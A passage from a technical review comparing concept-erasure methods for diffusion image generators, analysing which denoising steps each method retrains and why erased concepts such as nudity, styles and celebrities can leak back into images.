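*TRCE* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the early steps. It first edits how the model processes the prompt, then retrains the model's predictions for the first half of the sampling run.

The first stage is a closed-form edit like UCE's, but it targets the end-of-prompt marker instead of the keywords. CLIP's text encoder places this marker after the last word, and each token's vector draws only on what comes before it, so the marker summarises the whole prompt. It carries the meaning even when a prompt implies nudity without naming it ("without clothes"). Chen and colleagues combined 20 synonyms with 15 sentence templates to get 300 unsafe prompts and paired each with a safe counterpart. They then solved for key and value matrices that treat the unsafe end marker like the safe one. Editing only the keywords left sexual content in 22.8%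 of test images, while editing only the end marker left it in 5.05%.

Zhou and colleagues found the same division on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Blanking the ordinary words removed Snoopy, but blanking the end markers worked better for nudity. Neither method worked reliably on FLUX, whose T5 encoder spreads meaning over all the tokens. TRCE's first stage may therefore not work on newer models.

For the second stage, the team ran the original model on unsafe prompts and stored the partly denoised images from the first 25 of 50 steps. At each one, the original model gives an unsafe prediction $f_u$ from the unsafe prompt and a safe one $f_s$ from its counterpart, both with strong guidance. The model in training, whose prediction is $\hat\varepsilon$, has the loss

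$$L_{\text{steer}}=\mathbb E\,\max\!\big(\|\hat\varepsilon-f_s\|^2-\|\hat\varepsilon-f_u\|^2+m,\;0\big).$$

The loss falls to zero once the prediction is closer to the safe target than to the unsafe one by a margin $m$, so it stops changing the prediction beyond that point. This loss applies to both the prompted and unprompted predictions. A second term keeps the unprompted prediction close to the original on harmless images over the entire run. Training changes only self-attention and the query matrices, and takes about five minutes on one graphics card.

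Chen and colleagues give two reasons for acting early. Sampling forms outlines first and details after a turning point, and in a deterministic sampler, changing one early prediction alters everything that follows. A small correction can then be enough, provided the prompt no longer pulls the image back. They cite Raya and Ambrogioni for the turning point, but those results only partly support acting early, because small disturbances well before that point die away. The steps around the turning point should therefore be the most useful ones to change.

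The team tested each stage separately on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives attack success rates for sexual content; all but the first column use adversarial prompts:

| Version | I2P | MMA | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 34.69% | 79.00% | 84.00% | 59.49% | 57.75% | 30.97 |
| Text edit only | 5.05% | 7.80% | 8.00% | 11.39% | 11.97% | 30.69 |
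| Early steering only | 13.86% | 35.00% | 48.00% | 26.76% | 35.00% | 31.04 |
| Both | 1.29% | 1.40% | 2.00% | 1.27% | 0.70% | 30.71 |

Of the two stages, early steering was much weaker on its own. Chen and colleagues explain that the prompt still guides the later steps, which add sexual content even after the early steps have been steered away from it. On MMA, the largest adversarial set, the combined rate would be about 3.5% if the two stages failed independently. The measured rate was 1.4%, which suggests that each stage makes the other more effective, as the researchers intended. The lowest rates are based on very few images; the 1.27% rate on Ring-A-Bell, for example, corresponds to a single prompt.

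The effect of early steering alone also depends on the concept. When the team erased all seven I2P categories together, early steering cut shocking images to 16% of their original rate, sexual images to 34% and hate images to 49%. For Van Gogh's style, a vision-language model recognised the painter in 95% of images before erasure and 20% after both stages. The paper doesn't report the stages separately for style, and with 20 prompts, each image accounts for 5 percentage points.

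### Which concepts should a late start miss?

The two methods differ less than their descriptions imply. For nudity, ANT erases from step 7 to the end and TRCE steers from step 0 to step 24, so they overlap from step 7 to step 24. Both methods also change weights that the model uses at every step, so their effects can extend beyond those ranges. ANT's erasure probably reaches some steps before its window, and TRCE's loss doesn't hold the prompted predictions fixed after step 24. TRCE's text edit also acts throughout the run. *EraseFlow* (2025), another fine-tuning method, reports that training only on early steps weakened its robustness and that including later ones made erasure substantially stronger, which fits the poor results of early steering alone.

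Which concepts a late start can still erase depends on the alternatives available. When ANT begins steering away from a celebrity at step 10, the image is already becoming a portrait, and another face fits the same layout. Similarly, a clothed body can replace a naked one. In the two-class calculation, a strong push also works until much later for two similar classes than for two very different ones.

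ANT should therefore have trouble with concepts that determine the coarse picture, such as night, snow or a particular season, which all settled early when Sammani and colleagues switched prompts. Some objects may be just as difficult. *SPARE* (2026) reports that switching the prompt from a green apple to a red one after the first few steps doesn't change the colour. On FLUX, the eraser of Zhou and colleagues couldn't reliably remove Snoopy when it started after step 6 of 30, equivalent to the step where ANT's celebrity window opens. Neither result rules out success for ANT, because it steers the image away from the concept instead of only removing the concept from the prompt.

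Neither paper tests this prediction. Li and colleagues use a different window for each of nudity, celebrities and styles and report numbers for all three, but they don't measure the effect of changing the window for a single concept. For objects, they show only pictures from a model with cats erased, and they don't list $t'$. Chen and colleagues fix their window at half the run and report no alternatives.

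Even a full set of windows would be hard to interpret while all steps share the same weights, because an eraser trained on late steps might remove an early concept through side effects on the early steps. Switching models during sampling would separate the effects on early and late steps. Using the original weights until $t'$ and ANT's weights afterwards would ensure that any erasure came from the later steps. Using TRCE's second-stage weights for the first 25 steps and the original weights afterwards would show how much of TRCE's steering depends on changes to the later steps, which it was never trained to make.

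## Choosing which steps to retrain for each concept

ANT uses one window of steps for all celebrities and another for all artists' styles. These windows are too coarse if the timing depends on what replaces the concept, because turning one actress into another should need later steps than turning her into a man with a shaved head. *SPARE* presents an eraser with a separate window for each pair of target and anchor. KSCU has a window for each kind of concept, SDErasure picks steps using the model's prediction errors, and GRACE trains on the same middle range for every concept. So far, fitting the window to the pair has brought only small gains over training at all steps.

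### Finding both ends of a window by switching prompts

SPARE trains a small add-on, a LoRA, that makes the target's name produce the anchor. For the same noisy image, the frozen original model $\theta^*$ receives the anchor's name $c_o$, the model in training receives the target's name $c_f$, and the loss pulls the second prediction towards the first:

$$L_{\text{forget}}=\mathbb E\,\big\|\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c_o,t)-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,c_f,t)\big\|^2 .$$

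Another term keeps the predictions for other concepts close to the original ones. The standard version draws $t$ uniformly from 1 to 1,000. The custom version draws $t$ only from timesteps at which the choice between target and anchor is still undecided and the prompt can affect that choice.

The researchers find those timesteps by switching between the two prompts partway through a run. Suppose the run starts with the target, and let $P(t)$ be the share of images that show the anchor after a switch at timestep $t$. After a very early switch, nearly every image shows the anchor, so the steps before the switch made no difference. After a very late one, nearly every image still shows the target. The window lies between these extremes:

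$$t_{\text{high}}=\min\{t: P(s)\approx1\text{ for all }s\ge t\},\qquad t_{\text{low}}=\max\{t: P(s)\approx0\text{ for all }s\le t\}.$$

This is the part of the run where a PCI curve falls from its top to its bottom. The paper describes the two bounds in words and doesn't say how close counts as "approximately", although a judge's mistakes affect the ends of such a curve most.

Two examples show how far the window can move. In a 30-step run of Stable Diffusion, switching the prompt from "green apple" to "red apple" after five steps left the apple green, but a fox could still become a dog after half the run. In the two-alternative calculation, the timing depends on the distance between the images, which can be large even when their meanings are similar. The apple's colour fills a large, even area, while a fox and a dog can share a pose, an outline and much of their colouring. The evidence for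 both pairs is a row of example pictures.

The test also doesn't show what happens after the window, because the second prompt stays on until the end. A model retrained only for the steps in the window would follow the target's prompt before it, imitate the anchor within it, and follow the target's prompt again afterwards. To learn whether the dog would then turn back into a fox, the researchers would need to switch back to the target's prompt at the end of the window. The direction of the switch can matter a great deal, as Sammani and colleagues found when they compared inserting a concept with deleting it.

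### Styles after 50 training steps

The researchers compared four ways of drawing $t$ on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 60 styles, 20 kinds of object, and classifiers that recognise them. They stopped after only 50 training steps and counted the images that the classifier still assigned to the erased style:

| Erased style → anchor | Late ($t$ = 1–600) | Early ($t$ = 400–1,000) | Uniform | Custom |
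|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artist Sketch → Bricks | 82% | 50% | 38% | 42% |
| Bricks → Byzantine | 2% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Cartoon → Cold Warm | 100% | 66% | 88% | 72% |
| Color Fantasy → Comic Etch | 26% | 76% | 34% | 32% |
| Comic Etch → Crayon | 60% | 72% | 34% | 46% |
| Cubism → Dadaism | 42% | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| Picasso → Cartoon | 0% | 52% | 22% | 4% |
| Average | 45% | 55% | 37% | 31% |

Late training beat early training for five of the seven styles, but early training did much better for the other two. Late training had no effect when the target was Cartoon. Using a single range of steps for all styles would therefore work badly for some of them, whether that range was early or late.

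The custom windows beat uniform sampling for four styles, lost for two and tied for one. Their average lead is 6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5 points across the seven pairs, so chance could explain it. A procedure that takes less compute might do as well. Training with each of the three ready-made ranges and keeping the best result for each style would have left 30% of images in the erased style, slightly fewer than the custom windows did. This comparison slightly favors the ready-made ranges, because it picks the best one for each style after seeing the scores.

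The paper also reports that late training comes last whenever early training beats uniform training, but the table has only one such pair, Cartoon → Cold Warm.

A test with only fifty training steps measures how quickly erasure begins, not how complete it eventually becomes. In the main benchmark test, which apparently used uniform sampling, about 1,550 training steps left 0.04% of images in the erased style. That leaves little room for a window to improve the erasure, though it can still shorten training or protect other content.

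### One actress, two replacements

The results for celebrities show most clearly that a window belongs to a pair. For Angelina Jolie, the switching test gave $t$ = 300–900 when the anchor was Vin Diesel and $t$ = 100–600 when it was Jennifer Lopez. In a 50-step run, these are steps 5 to 35 and steps 20 to 45. The table gives CLIP scores between the images and the erased person's name, where lower means better erasure:

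| Erased person → anchor | Window ($t$) | Original | Uniform, 100 steps | Custom, 100 steps | Uniform, later | Custom, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jolie → Vin Diesel | 300–900 | 0.3221 | 0.3118 | 0.3037 | 0.2883 | 0.2874 |
| Jolie → Jennifer Lopez | 100–600 | 0.3221 | 0.3048 | 0.3025 | 0.2912 | 0.2896 |
| George W. Bush → Michael Jackson | 300–850 | 0.3186 | 0.2379 | 0.2335 | 0.2294 | 0.2243 |
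| Colin Powell → Barack Obama | 100–650 | 0.3456 | 0.2731 | 0.2642 | 0.2630 | 0.2621 |

The custom windows scored slightly better in all eight comparisons, by 0.002 to 0.009 after 100 training steps and by 0.001 to 0.005 at the later checkpoint. On average, they made the score fall 13% further than uniform sampling did after 100 steps, and 4% further at the later checkpoint. CLIP scores also don't measure whether anyone would still recognise the person. A face-recognition test, like the one in ANT's evaluation, would have been more informative.

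The gains should be small because the windows are wide. Each window covers 50% to 60% of the timesteps, so at least half of uniform draws already fall inside it. Even if every draw outside the window were wasted, the custom version would learn at most about twice as fast.

Its stronger advantage may be that it preserves more of the original image. When the researchers replaced Powell with Obama, uniform training also changed the pose, the colours and the size of the face in the frame, whereas training on a late window, $t$ = 100–650, changed mainly the facial features, as one would hope. However, only example pictures support this, and the paper doesn't measure how much of the original composition survived.

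### The anchor also affects the speed

In a separate test, the researchers erased "gas pump" from the model nine times, each time with a different anchor from Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished kinds of object. They used FID to compare real photographs of gas pumps with photographs of each anchor. Trucks were the most similar to gas pumps, with an FID of 192, and chainsaws the least, with 347. After 250 training steps, the classifier still recognised a gas pump in 6% of images with trucks as the anchor and 74% with chainsaws. After 500 steps, the figures were 0% and 42%.

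A similar anchor therefore seems easier to learn, but FID only roughly predicts how quickly the model learns it. Churches and parachutes both had an FID of about 211 from gas pumps, but after 250 steps, 14% of the images were unchanged with churches as the anchor, compared with 82% with parachutes.

If a late window is paired with an anchor similar to the erased concept, fast erasure may come from the similarity rather than the window. A fair comparison of windows uses the same anchor for each, as in the style and celebrity tests.

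Finding the windows also requires a judge, either a person or a model, that can tell the two alternatives apart. The researchers used people or trained models and found that CLIP was not always reliable. They also tried comparing the two prompts' cross-attention maps instead, but the maps looked too much alike because many images have their subject in the centre. Judging is hardest for two similar faces, where a precise window would be most useful.

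### KSCU: a fixed table for each kind of concept

KSCU, short for Key Step Concept Unlearning, avoids the search. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process*, assign each kind of concept a fixed share of a 50-step run:

| Kind of concept | Steps in training | Training updates |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | last 70% (from step 15) | 750 |
| Objects | last 70% (from step 15) | 700 |
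| Styles | last 50% (from step 25) | 500 |
| Particular people or landmarks | last 20% (from step 40) | 200 |

They reason that late steps supply the details that distinguish a concept from similar ones. Changing only the details that make an animal a wolf should therefore be enough to erase the wolf and let a dog appear instead.

Within each window, a list called the Key Step Table sets the order in which steps are trained. The program that builds it takes a first step $S$, a last step $E$ and a number of repeats. It writes the sequence of steps from $S$ to $E$ eight times, then moves the start forward by one step and writes the shorter sequence eight times. It keeps shortening the sequence this way until the list is long enough. Each training update uses the next entry.

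The moving start is meant to concentrate training on later steps, but with $S=15$ and $E=49$, it only reaches step 17 in 700 updates. Step 15 receives 8 updates, step 16 receives 16, and every later step receives 20 or 21, so KSCU trains almost evenly on the last two thirds of the run.

KSCU's fixed order saves time because each update can reuse the image from the previous one, denoised by one more step. It starts from fresh noise only when the sequence restarts. ESD has to generate a new partly denoised image for every update, which takes longer for later steps. Training to erase nudity took 546 seconds with KSCU and 2,557 with ESD.

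KSCU uses ESD's training target with an erasure strength of 1, and makes two additions. Near the end of training, it varies the wording of the target prompt, for example by paraphrasing it or shuffling its words, and adds noise to the text vectors. It also pushes the unprompted prediction slightly away from the concept, more strongly at later steps.

Zhang and colleagues included the unprompted prediction because of an experiment that also gives evidence about when nudity forms. They started Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the prompt "naked woman" and dropped the prompt partway through sampling. Even when they dropped it after 5 of 50 steps, the network still produced explicit nudity. When they dropped it after 30 steps, the result was almost the same as in a full run with the prompt.

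This result is a useful addition because PCI's list of concepts left out nudity, although it covers only one prompt. It conflicts with the paper's conclusion that the first 30% of steps contribute little to the concept. By step 5, the image can already contain enough to keep developing into a nude. An eraser that starts at step 15 can still succeed because it steers away from the concept, which is a stronger intervention than dropping the prompt.

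### How much of KSCU's improvement comes from the window?

The researchers trained both ESD and KSCU on different parts of the run. "Nudity removed" is the reduction in exposed body regions that NudeNet detected, from a starting total of 575, and the attack column gives the success rate of adversarial prompts:

| Method and steps | Nudity removed | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, all steps | 88.2% | 73.7% | 15.4 |
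| ESD, last 70% | 85.9% | 80.9% | 15.2 |
| ESD, first 70% | 90.4% | 57.7% | 69.7 |
| KSCU, all steps | 96.0% | 54.5% | 18.8 |
| KSCU, first 70% | 91.1% | 59.8% | 15.6 |
| KSCU, last 80% | 96.1% | 48.1% | 14.3 |
| KSCU, last 70% | 96.5% | 47.2% | 14.1 |
| KSCU, last 60% | 79.7% | 85.3% | 15.7 |

Most of KSCU's lead over ESD at removing nudity comes from parts of the method other than its choice of steps. KSCU removed 96.0% of nudity when trained on every step, and restricting training to the last 70% of steps added half a percentage point. The restriction had clearer benefits for FID, which fell, and for robustness, as fewer attacks succeeded. For plain ESD, the same restriction hardly changed FID and made attacks more successful, so whether training only on later steps helps depends on the rest of the training method.

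Likewise, training on early steps can evidently ruin a model, but it doesn't always. When the researchers trained ESD on the first 70% of steps, its FID rose to 69.7, and they took this collapse as a reason to avoid the early part of the run. But KSCU didn't collapse when trained on the first 70%, and its FID was 15.6.

The largest change in the table comes between training on the last 70% of steps and the last 60%. Starting at step 20 instead of step 15 reduced the nudity removed by almost 17 points and nearly doubled the attack success rate. If this result is reliable, missing the right starting point by five steps can undo most of the benefit, and the mistake wouldn't be visible from a fixed table. But the result appears to come from one training run per setting. The narrower window also worsened FID more, which is odd if training on fewer steps does less damage, so some of the change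 may be random.

KSCU is a compromise between erasing concepts and preserving image quality. In the same test, ANT removed 99.9% of the nudity and let only 5.3% of attacks through, but its FID was 25.4. KSCU preserved images much better but failed on nearly half of the adversarial prompts. The paper ranks KSCU first with a combined score of 0.92, against 0.78 for ANT. That score multiplies nudity removal by image quality, each rescaled between the worst and best methods, and doesn't include resistance to attacks.

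On styles from UnlearnCanvas, KSCU and ESD both erased 100%, and KSCU kept 88.7% of the other styles recognisable, compared with 85.7% for ESD. On objects, KSCU erased 70.0%, and ESD, which trains on the whole run, erased 68.6%. KSCU's narrower window is therefore probably not why 30% of objects survived, even though objects take shape early.

The window for particular people and landmarks is the hardest to believe. In the paper's example pictures, training on the last ten steps turns the Eiffel Tower into a highway and the Titanic into a small boat. Changes confined to those steps shouldn't be able to do that, since Tinaz and colleagues found that late pushes altered little beyond texture. If the window is right, the training must have changed the model's behaviour at earlier steps through the shared weights. However, the paper's appendix starts the window at step 40, while its main text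 gives step 15 for everything except styles. Starting at step 15 would make the pictures much less surprising.

### SDErasure: using the model as its own classifier

An eraser can also look for a concept's important steps without finishing any images. A diffusion classifier uses an image generator to decide which of two descriptions fits a picture. It adds noise to the picture, has the network predict that noise once with each description, and chooses the description that gives the smaller error. For pictures of a target $c$ and an alternative description $c'$, the advantage of the correct description at timestep $t$ is

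$$D(t)=\mathbb E\Big[\big\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,c',t)\big\|^2-\big\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\big\|^2\Big].$$

Where $D(t)$ is large, the concept's name makes a large difference to what the network predicts.

Miao, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *SDErasure* that each concept depends on a small group of critical timesteps. Their method selects these timesteps with a diffusion classifier and retrains the model at them. A loss called Score Rematching moves the model's predictions for the target towards those for an anchor, though one version of the method needs no anchor. Two further terms protect the early steps and unrelated concepts, as similar terms do in ANT.

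The classifier is faster than a switching test. Testing 50 timesteps with 100 pictures and two descriptions takes 10,000 passes through the network. A switching test as thorough as PCI's takes about 500,000 with guidance, or roughly half as many if runs with the same seed share their early steps. The classifier also removes the need for an outside judge.

However, the selected steps depend on which alternative description the target is compared with. In the two-alternative example, an ideal network's advantage for one class over the other is $4m^2\bar\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)$. This peaks at $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$ however far apart the classes are, so comparing the target with its anchor would select steps around 32 of 50 for every pair. Comparing the target with the unprompted prediction works better in this example, because that prediction also becomes accurate once the image has settled on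 a class. The advantage then peaks near step 5 for the very different pair and near step 24 for the similar one. Real images vary in many directions and real networks are imperfect, but the example shows that a selection rule can produce a clear peak that has little to do with when the concept forms.

A large $D(t)$ also shows only that the network can distinguish the alternatives at that step. Testing finished images is the only way to establish whether retraining at that step alone will keep the concept out of them.

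Miao and colleagues report that SDErasure lowered FID from 9.51 to 6.74 while removing the target. In the earlier comparison of nudity erasers from *Not All Steps Matter*, SDErasure did well on ordinary prompts and some attacks, but it failed on Ring-A-Bell prompts almost as often as ESD, which doesn't select steps. Choosing steps by concept evidently doesn't protect a model against every kind of prompt.

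### GRACE: one range for everything

*GRACE* uses the simplest rule, training its adapters on $t$ = 400–800 for every concept. Its loss helps explain this range. At each training step, the method decodes the provisional clean image and uses CLIP to compare it with a safe version of the prompt, made by removing the target's direction from the prompt's text vector. At very high noise, the provisional image is too vague for CLIP to judge, so the loss would provide little useful training signal. A method that compares noise predictions directly may not have this problem.

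The paper doesn't test other ranges. It also doesn't avoid choosing a time for each concept, because it moves part of the choice to generation. There, the method multiplies the adapter's output by

$$\eta(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta(t-t_{\text{start}})}} ,$$

where $t$ counts down through the 50 steps and $t_{\text{start}}$ differs between concepts. With $\beta=1$, the adapter goes from almost off to almost fully on over about six steps around $t_{\text{start}}$ and can then act until the end. It therefore also acts in the last 20 steps, at noise levels on which it was never trained.

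A second factor switches the adapter on only when the current image features point strongly enough in directions that GRACE associates with the target. Without this factor, GRACE still reduced the nudity rate to 0%, but FID on harmless images worsened from 19.27 to 27.50. Checking for the concept therefore substantially reduced the damage to other images, regardless of the training range.

The numbers given earlier as GRACE's best timesteps, from 0.2 for Van Gogh's style to 0.7 for the celebrity Ariana, are actually weights on a penalty that limits which features the adapter may change. They are therefore not evidence that Van Gogh's style forms later than nudity.

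GRACE takes about five minutes of preparation and seven minutes of fine-tuning per concept. It erased all nudity in a test with Ring-A-Bell prompts. A stronger attack, which searches directly for harmful text vectors, still produced nudity in 41.5% of images, compared with 92.0% for the original model. Erasure was also less complete on other generators, where nudity fell from 31.6% to 10.7% on SDXL and from 30.0% to 12.6% on FLUX.1-schnell. The paper used the same scheme on each but didn't examine whether the time range contributed to the weaker results.

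### Different windows, similar claims

Put on a common 50-step scale, the training windows for the same targets differ widely:

| Target | ANT | KSCU | GRACE | SPARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 7–49 | 15–49 | 10–30 | – |
| Celebrities | 10–49 | 40–49 | 10–30 | 5–35 to 20–45 |
| Styles | 3–49 | 25–49 | 10–30 | varies by pair |

For celebrities, KSCU and GRACE train on windows of steps that don't overlap, yet both papers show the erased person replaced by someone else. The two windows therefore can't both be the only steps that matter. Many different windows may work well enough when the erasure training is strong, or training on one window may change what the model does at other steps, because all steps share the same weights.

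Under either explanation, an exact window would matter less for erasing the target than for limiting the damage to everything else. If strength makes up for timing, a badly placed window should still work if the erasure is stronger. If the effect spreads through the weights, the window chosen for training gives little control over when the eraser acts. SPARE's add-on makes this easy to test because it can be switched on and off during generation. Running it only between $t=900$ and $t=300$ would show whether the window measured for Jolie and Vin Diesel is enough to replace her.

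## Why erasing at only some steps lets the concept return

An eraser that acts at only some steps can start after the concept has formed, or stop while the prompt can still bring it back. It also has no effect on a run that begins after the last step it covers. Each case results in leakage, meaning the concept appears in the finished image despite the eraser.

### Starting late, with a half-made church

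Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, measured how much less effective erasure is when it starts late. They let the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 run the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps, then had a copy with the concept erased finish the image from the same prompt. The "when" in their title means "under what conditions", but this test also shows how much the first steps matter. It covered seven erasure methods, ten objects (including churches, parachutes and golf balls) and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol.

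Four of the erasers are familiar: UCE, its successor RECE, and the two variants of ESD. STEREO searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains the model against them. Gradient ascent trains the model on pictures of the concept to raise the loss instead of lowering it. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the concept better, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original.

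The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased object. The last column gives the recognition rate for objects that the model was supposed to keep:

| Eraser | Erased model throughout | After 5 original steps | After 10 original steps | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
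| ESD-u | 1.0 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

The unedited model scored 78.0%. When UCE started ten steps late, the objects appeared at four fifths of that rate, even though the eraser was active for the remaining 80% of the run. With STEREO, the object never appeared when the eraser was active throughout, but it appeared in a fifth of images with the delay.

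The church returns because the network's prediction depends on the partly denoised image as well as the prompt. Erasure changes how the network responds to the word "church", but the image already contains a church's outline, and the network can still complete it.

How a method steers the model also matters. Lu and colleagues gave UCE an empty anchor, so its weights stop steering toward the church but don't steer away from it. This resembles deleting the word from the prompt, which Sammani and colleagues found stops working early in the run. Both versions of ESD do steer away from the church, and ESD-u leaked much less than UCE after ten steps. But ESD-x leaked nearly as much as UCE, perhaps because it leaves self-attention unchanged. Both ESD models may also have been weaker than usual, since they were trained for 200 rounds instead of a thousand.

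### Disturbed guidance or lowered likelihood

Lu and colleagues propose two accounts of what erasure does to a model, and the difference between them helps explain the table. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image $x$ given a prompt $c$ splits into two parts:

$$\log p(x\mid c)=\log p(x)+\log p(c\mid x)+\text{constant}.$$

An eraser can disturb the second part, so that the concept's name steers the model toward something else. Lu and colleagues call this guidance-based avoidance. The model remains as likely as before to produce a church when no prompt asks for one, so it readily completes a half-formed church. An eraser can instead lower the first part, making churches improbable whatever the prompt. Lu and colleagues call this destruction-based removal, which should make a half-formed church turn into something else.

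ESD shows that an erasing method's effect can differ from what it was designed to do. Gandikota and colleagues derived it from a formula that makes pictures of the concept less probable, but their loss trains only the prediction that includes the concept's name. Lu and colleagues place both variants of ESD, along with UCE, closer to disturbing guidance than to lowering the concept's likelihood. They place gradient ascent and Task Vector closer to lowering likelihood, partly because these methods tend to replace the concept with the same alternative each time, while ESD produces varied replacements.

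Gradient ascent damages the model considerably, with the classifier recognising other objects in only 52.2% of images. But that damage alone can't explain why the method resists the partly generated church, because it is too small to account for the fall from 78.0% to 3.2% on the erased objects.

Another test altered the denoising path by adding extra random noise at each step. The researchers made two dozen attempts per prompt and kept the image with the highest CLIP similarity to the concept. The erased object appeared in 22% to 31% of the selected images for UCE and the two ESD variants, 11% to 13% for Task Vector and RECE, and under 3% for gradient ascent and STEREO.

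Picking the best attempt inflates these rates, so they show what a persistent user might get rather than how often a single run produces the erased concept. Much of the effect also came from ordinary randomness, since a standard sampler that adds fresh noise raised UCE's rate to 16.9%, compared with 21.9% for the stronger version. The theoretical argument establishes only that the chance of recovery is above zero, and it assumes that the model retains some trace of the concept.

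Their other tests mostly rank the erasers similarly. Searching for a text vector that restores the erased object succeeded in 71.2% of images for UCE, 6.2% for Task Vector and 0.6% for gradient ascent. Despite Task Vector's low rate, a model erased with it could still fill in a missing part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The recognition rates from this filling-in test are hard to interpret because the researchers masked only the central fifth of each picture, so the classifier also saw the untouched rest. The final version of the study added a test that steers generation with a classifier. Lu and colleagues concluded from all the tests that most erasers rely on disturbed guidance.

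In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) later added activation patterns from the original model to erased copies. This brought back mainly objects and nudity, while most styles and copyrighted characters recovered little. The added patterns carry information about the concept, so recovery doesn't prove that the erased model still contained it. The same objection applies to the half-made church. The objection matters for claims about what erasure removed from a model, but much less for leakage, because a late eraser always receives an image that the unerased steps have already shaped.

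### Stopping early, with the prompt still active

If an eraser acts only on the early steps, the concept's name is still in the prompt during the later ones. At the usual guidance strength, the sampler multiplies the name's effect by 7.5 at each of those steps. The erasure therefore lasts only if the early steps leave an image that the later ones can't turn back into the concept.

It is harder to stop erasing early when the replacement has a similar outline to the erased concept. Suppose an eraser for dogs steers the early steps toward a fox and then stops. The prompt still contains "dog", and the fox's legs, pose and fur would also suit a dog, so the image can still become one, as it did in the prompt-switching test from *SPARE*. An eraser that turns a red apple green could probably stop much sooner, because the colour settles early.

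The usual advice is to choose an anchor similar to the erased concept. This helps an eraser that starts late, because the partly formed image can still change into the anchor. But when an eraser stops early, the remaining steps can turn a similar anchor back into the erased concept, so a more distant anchor should be safer.

The two-class calculation gives both deadlines. Let $L_e$ be the log-odds that the eraser can add against the concept, and $L_p$ the log-odds that the prompt can add in its favour. An image near the centre of its class has log-odds of $2a^2$ for that class, and $a$ grows during the run. So

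$$\text{a late start still works while } 2a^2<L_e,\qquad \text{an early stop is safe once } 2a^2>L_p .$$

If the two pushes are equally strong, the deadlines coincide. With the earlier value of 4.6, they both fall at about step 7 of 50 for the very different pair and step 34 for the similar pair. A short window can then work if it spans the deadline and allows enough steps for the image to change. A window that lies entirely before or after the deadline fails, even if it is longer.

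A stronger prompt widens the gap between the latest start and the safe stopping point. If the prompt makes the concept 999 times as common as the alternative, instead of 99 times, $L_p$ rises to 6.9. For the similar pair, the safe stopping point then moves to about step 44, while the latest start stays at step 34. Adversarial prompts may work partly in this way, though the calculation treats the prompt's effect as constant and ignores variation between individual images.

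For Ban and colleagues' negative prompts, the latest start that worked and the earliest safe stop both fell around step 10 of 30. This agreement is encouraging but rests on very few images.

The effect of stopping an eraser early also depends on the sampler. In a deterministic run, only the network's predictions can change the image after the eraser stops. A sampler that adds fresh noise can disturb features that seemed settled, and the prompt can then influence them again. Lu and colleagues' noise test makes this plausible, but their erasers were active at every step, so the effect on an eraser that stops early is an inference.

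### Runs that skip the early steps

Image-to-image editing adds noise to an existing picture up to an intermediate level, then denoises from there with a new prompt. If denoising starts at $t=600$ on a 50-step schedule, it skips the first 20 steps. Safe Denoiser, which acts only above $t=780$, would never switch on. TRCE's early steering would run for only five of its 25 steps, although its text edit would still apply.

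A window that counts steps instead of noise levels opens at the start of the edit, when the picture already has much of its layout, and may close after a few steps. A warm-up counted in steps would delay safety guidance even further. These consequences follow from how the samplers work, not from measured leakage rates.

The most closely related measurements are for another editing technique, inversion, which runs the sampler backwards to find starting noise that reproduces a given picture. Inversion skips no steps, but the noise it finds already carries information about the picture. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested ESD, UCE and Receler, an eraser trained against adversarial prompts, on ten kinds of animal and vehicle. With ordinary prompts, the erased concept appeared in 26.5% of images for ESD, 18.5% for UCE and 15.0% for Receler, compared with 96.1% for the unedited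 model. When generation started from inverted noise with an empty prompt, the rate exceeded 90% for ESD and UCE.

That figure overstates how much of the concept the models retain. The erased model did both the inversion and the regeneration, so the regeneration roughly retraced the inversion and would tend to return the picture regardless of what the model had learned. In a fairer test, the original model did the inversion, and the concept still appeared in more than half of the images for most classes when the prompt was empty. An eraser that works mainly through the concept's name has little to act on when the prompt is empty.

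Weng and colleagues reduced the leakage by up to 40% by locating the concept at one chosen step and replacing that region with fresh noise. This helps because the concept had already formed there, and the noise lets something else form instead. In Lu and colleagues' test, the image had already formed without the concept, so adding noise did harm by letting the concept return.

### Two prompts through two windows

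The examples below use the prompts "a nude figure on a beach" and "a church in the style of Van Gogh", each with an eraser that covers either the beginning or the end of the run. The nudity results come from the window test in *Not All Steps Matter*, which used many adversarial prompts, so they give the odds for such a prompt, not the outcome for the beach prompt itself.

| Prompt | When the eraser acts | Likely result | Basis |
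|---|---|---|---|
| Nude figure | First 5 of 30 steps | Nudity in 38% of images, about twice the rate with full-run erasure | Measured |
| Nude figure | Last 10 of 30 steps | Nudity in 67%, compared with 70% without an eraser | Measured |
| Van Gogh church | First 5 of 30 steps | Brushwork and colours partly return | Inferred |
| Van Gogh church | All but the first 5 of 50 steps | The style returns when UCE finishes the image | One published example |

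With the early eraser, the first steps probably produce a beach and a clothed or indistinct figure. More than half of the prompt's measured influence comes after those steps, and the later steps can add bare skin within the same outline. Measurements show that nudity returns, but this explanation is inferred. With the late eraser, the unclothed body has presumably formed before suppression begins.

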